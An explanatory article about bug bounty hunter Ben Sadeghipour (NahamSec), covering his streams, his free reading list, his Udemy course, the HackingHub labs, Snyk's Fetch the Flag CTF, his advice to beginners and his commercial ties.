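His early Twitch streams showed him in an almost empty room, with a webcam and an old laptop. He meant them as entertainment, which is what most people go to Twitch for. When viewers said he would struggle with a CTF puzzle and he solved it in seconds, he taunted them as he would have in a video game. He thought the streams did so little for anyone else that he sometimes wanted to delete his account.

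He became known for "Recon Sundays" and for interviews with other bug bounty hunters. Recon is easier to show live than an attack because much of it consists of searching public records, while a hacker who finds a serious flaw on camera reveals it to every viewer before the company can fix it. Sadeghipour told SecurityTrails that his viewers know him as a "die-hard" fan of crt.sh, a website that searches public records of the certificates other sites use to prove their identity. Each certificate lists the web addresses it covers, so a search can turn up company addresses that don't appear on its home page.

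As Sadeghipour interviewed more people, he began to hear that viewers were learning by watching him work. Even when he found no flaws, he had been explaining why he looked at one thing and not another. Later, when he went to message a top-ranked hacker, he found several old messages the hacker had sent him while watching his streams. He had never answered them. He told Delinea that this changed his mind about the value of streaming. He did not name the hacker, who might have succeeded without the streams.

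On his streams, viewers who expected a "super hacker" saw him work slowly, doing things by hand that a single command could have done and searching the web for the basics. Once, while writing a short script, he had to look up how to write a loop and found he had left out a semicolon. The audience laughed, but some viewers were systems administrators and developers who suggested faster commands, which made him more efficient. He told GOTO that 90% of his job is Googling, and that a hacker should learn to find an answer within three or four searches.

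A published bug report describes the route that worked and leaves most of this out, so a beginner who has spent three hours getting nowhere can't tell whether that is normal. Sadeghipour thinks his searches made people feel more comfortable about not knowing things. Joseph Carson, who interviewed him for Delinea, considered the dead ends the most educational part of a stream, because viewers can see when a hacker gives up on an idea and goes back to earlier findings. Both men were speaking from experience and had no study to cite. Their argument is most convincing for viewers who know enough to follow what is on the screen, since a novice may not recognise a dead end until the hacker points it out.

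### Text, video and the size of his audience

Sadeghipour thinks people absorb technical detail better in writing than from video. He once asked his Twitter followers whether they would rather read a write-up or watch and listen to one, and by his account everyone chose reading. People who answer polls on Twitter may like reading more than most, but Carson gave a practical reason for the same preference. A reader can follow written instructions at any speed without having to keep stopping a video.

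Sadeghipour's edited YouTube videos are shorter than a stream, but editing can remove the mistakes that Carson found useful. Someone else edits the videos because Sadeghipour has no editing experience. His earlier work in digital marketing helped him build a brand and an audience.

His YouTube channel had 26,000 subscribers in October 2020, according to Intigriti's *top 20 bug bounty youtube channels to follow in 2020* (2020). By April 2024 it had 125,000 subscribers and 321 videos, according to Playboard's *About 256 channels for "pentest"*, an average gain of about 2,400 subscribers a month. His Snyk author page lists 188,000 subscribers. If that figure was current in February 2026, the channel gained about 2,900 a month after April 2024.

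Subscriber counts are a poor guide to how many people are watching. In the Playboard list, Heath Adams's channel, The Cyber Mentor, had 713,000 subscribers but 4,601 views over seven days, while Sadeghipour's had 10,439 views, though one week may not be typical.

Teaching also left him less time to learn. He told Delinea in late 2022 that he had neglected his own studies for a year and a half or two. Once he worked for himself, he set aside time for them each week. He also enrolled in a course on building complete web applications, partly so he could make his own practice labs.

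### The free reading list

Sadeghipour started a free reading list, *Resources-for-Beginner-Bug-Bounty-Hunters* (NahamSec, 2019), on the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2019. In a later version, Brocious, 0xAshFox and NahamSec (2020) wrote that newcomers usually first ask how to get started and what to read. The list's sections include web basics, books, tools, practice labs, types of flaw, mobile hacking and coding.

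Fellow hacker Hakluke called it well organised and "quite comprehensive" in *Hakluke's huge list of resources for beginner hackers* (August 2021). Hakluke also warned beginners against trying to finish everything on such lists and recommended learning a little regularly.

By March 2025, more than 11,000 GitHub users had starred the list, which works like a bookmark, and almost 2,000 had copied it. The number of people who learned from it is probably smaller, because people can bookmark a reading list and never open it again. Sadeghipour had last changed it in July 2024.

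### A course with a company to attack

His course on Udemy, a marketplace for online lessons, goes further by giving students something to hack. Comidoc's *Intro to Bug Bounty Hunting and Web Application Hacking* (2021) lists July 2020 as the course's creation date and February 2021 as the date Comidoc first recorded it. Sadeghipour was still discussing it as a new course in 2021, so he probably spent several months preparing it.

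The course covers more than ten types of flaw, according to Class Central's *Intro to Bug Bounty Hunting and Web Application Hacking*. For each one, he explains how the flaw works and students exploit it in a lab. They then attack a fake organisation, where they have to find the flaws themselves. Other lessons cover recon, reading a programme's scope, writing a report and getting a first invitation to a private programme. The course's sales description also has a CTF-style flag in the middle.

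Sadeghipour told SecurityTrails that most Udemy courses did not offer both examples and labs. He also said his own course "doesn't promise to make you rich or a top hacker". According to the sales description, students should not lose heart if they don't find a bug immediately. He offers to answer relevant questions within 48 hours, but wants students to search the web and try things first.

Comidoc lists 29,101 students and an average rating of 4.53 out of 5 from 3,424 reviews. Only about 12% of the students left a review, and the rating does not measure how many later found a flaw in a real company's systems. Multiplying the regular price of $74.99 by the number of students would overstate his income, since Udemy often discounts courses and keeps part of the price.

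He had expanded the course to more than 11 hours of video by August 2024. NetworkChuck Academy offers paying subscribers a course with the same title and teacher, *Intro to Bug Bounty Hunting and Web Application Hacking*, which has 82 videos totalling about four and a half hours. It may be an earlier or shortened version.

Sadeghipour also teaches in person, and gave a talk and a masterclass at YOW! Sydney in 2024. According to YOW!, he has made training materials for OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, and for DEF CON and BSides events.

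### HackingHub

In January 2024, Sadeghipour co-founded HackingHub, which turned the practice labs into a business. HackingHub's *Learn to hack, for the real world* lists three other people in the company's leadership: Adam Langley, the lead developer; John Hammond, who built NahamCon's contests; and Todd Bailey, who handles marketing. It does not identify which of them founded the company with him.

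HackingHub calls its labs "hubs" and bases them on bug bounty reports, current flaws and penetration tests, in which a company hires people to attack its systems. A learner who starts a hub gets a separate copy of the vulnerable system on a cloud server and can attack it without touching a real company's data. Sadeghipour's own bug bounty course on the site has more than 100 labs.

Snyk hosted its 2026 Fetch the Flag contest with Sadeghipour on HackingHub. The contest ran for 24 hours from noon Eastern Time on 12 February, and players could enter alone or in teams of up to five. More than 2,500 people from 93 countries took part in 2025, according to Snyk's *Play Fetch the Flag with us*.

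Snyk presented the contest as suitable for all levels of experience, but most teams did not get far. In *Snyk Fetch The Flag CTF 2026*, Denton (2026), a college student, describes solving three of the 22 challenges in a couple of hours and finishing 178th out of 1,539 teams, ahead of almost nine in ten. Many teams may have signed up and barely played.

Players could keep learning after the competition ended, because Snyk published official solutions on 23 February and let people launch the challenges again on HackingHub. Sadeghipour had argued for this way of learning in Snyk's *4 Reasons Why CTFs Are One of the Best Ways to Grow* (2026). He wrote that "the real learning happens" when the solutions come out, because players can see which assumptions others made and whether they had missed one small thing or misunderstood the whole problem. He had learned bug hunting in much the same way,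 from HackerOne's published reports.

### His advice to beginners

Sadeghipour recommends that beginners first learn how the web works. He told Delinea that a web hacker should understand what a port is, what the headers in a web request do and how a server such as Apache delivers a page. They don't have to become programmers, but he suggests learning the 10% to 20% that most programming languages share, such as loops and functions. Someone who knows no HTML or JavaScript can paste in another hacker's cross-site scripting attack, but will not understand why it works or how to adapt it. He thinks developers have an advantage because they already know how to build the things they want to break.

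The next step is practice labs. In his 2022 GOTO interview he recommended TryHackMe, Hack The Box, PentesterLab and CTF Challenge, and said such sites were free or cost about $10 to $12 a month. He also suggested the free lessons from PortSwigger, which makes Burp Suite, a program for inspecting and changing the traffic between a browser and a website.

After the labs, he sends beginners to unpaid vulnerability disclosure programmes, where they face less competition from top hackers and less risk of reporting a flaw someone else has already reported. A bug bounty programme usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, so a beginner can find a valid one and still earn nothing. In his 2024 article for Snyk, Sadeghipour wrote that unpaid programmes also let hackers learn their strengths, develop a method and build momentum before trying paid ones.

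He expects beginners to ask for help, but to ask properly. He told Delinea that he gets many messages that say only "hey", and others asking him to break into an ex-boyfriend's account. He is more likely to answer someone who puts the question in the first line and explains what they have already tried.

### Should beginners work for free?

The obvious objection to unpaid programmes is that companies get valuable work for nothing. Sadeghipour told GOTO that the programmes give hackers a way to reach companies that are not ready to pay. That explains why a company might open one, but not why a hacker should spend weeks testing for it. He gives a better answer in his Snyk article, because a beginner who finds a valid flaw on an unpaid programme gains more than one who finds only duplicates on a paid one.

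Students can learn many of the same skills in a lab without doing free work for companies. But the flaws in a lab are planted for them to find, and no company decides whether a report matters. Unpaid programmes are most useful to people who have never had a real report accepted, and they become less useful with each report. Sadeghipour's advice therefore makes sense for a short stage between labs and paid work, though he does not say how long that stage should last.

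He didn't follow this order himself, since he tested Yahoo for money while reporting flaws elsewhere for points. But few people were hunting bounties then, and a beginner now faces far more competition on paid programmes.

### What he sells

Sadeghipour now earns money from several of the steps he recommends. A beginner who takes his advice to practise in labs may become a HackingHub customer, and his free reading list links to his HackingHub course above the table of contents, under a heading that identifies the course as his own. He was already recommending labs in 2022, before HackingHub existed, and the ones he named belonged to other companies. He therefore probably did not invent the advice to sell the product, although he already had a Udemy course with its own labs.

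He also advises Caido, according to his BSides Nashville biography. Caido makes a competitor to Burp Suite, so his role is relevant to any comparison he makes between the two. It is unclear from the biography whether Caido pays him.

His article on the benefits of CTFs appeared on Snyk's website 16 days before Fetch the Flag, and he ended it by inviting readers to register. But he also wrote that CTFs are no substitute for "hands-on experience in a real environment".

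Sadeghipour does not tell everyone to buy a course. He told Delinea that people could find plenty of resources online on their own, and that "you've got to stop learning at some point and start executing".

### Teaching about AI

Sadeghipour says little about AI in his written advice. In his seven tips for Snyk in January 2024, he recommended scripts and keyboard shortcuts for boring tasks but did not mention AI. By his February 2025 interview on the Phillip Wylie Show, he was advising people to use AI tools to support manual skills.

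He discussed the subject at more length in Snyk's *How AI Impacts Reconnaissance and Bug Bounties*, an undated video interview that covers the risks of relying on AI tools and whether using them is lazy. He had raised a similar worry about automated scanners in 2021, when he told SecurityTrails that he used some but usually avoided them because they "can make you lazy" and hackers learn less from them.

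Fetch the Flag let players practise on a separate category of AI challenges. Snyk's *Fetch the Flag CTF 2026* (2026) lists official solutions to 21 challenges, including five in AI and five in web hacking, Sadeghipour's speciality. One of the AI challenges is called "Vibecoding", a term for getting an AI system to write software from a plain-language description. Snyk does not say which challenges, if any, Sadeghipour wrote.
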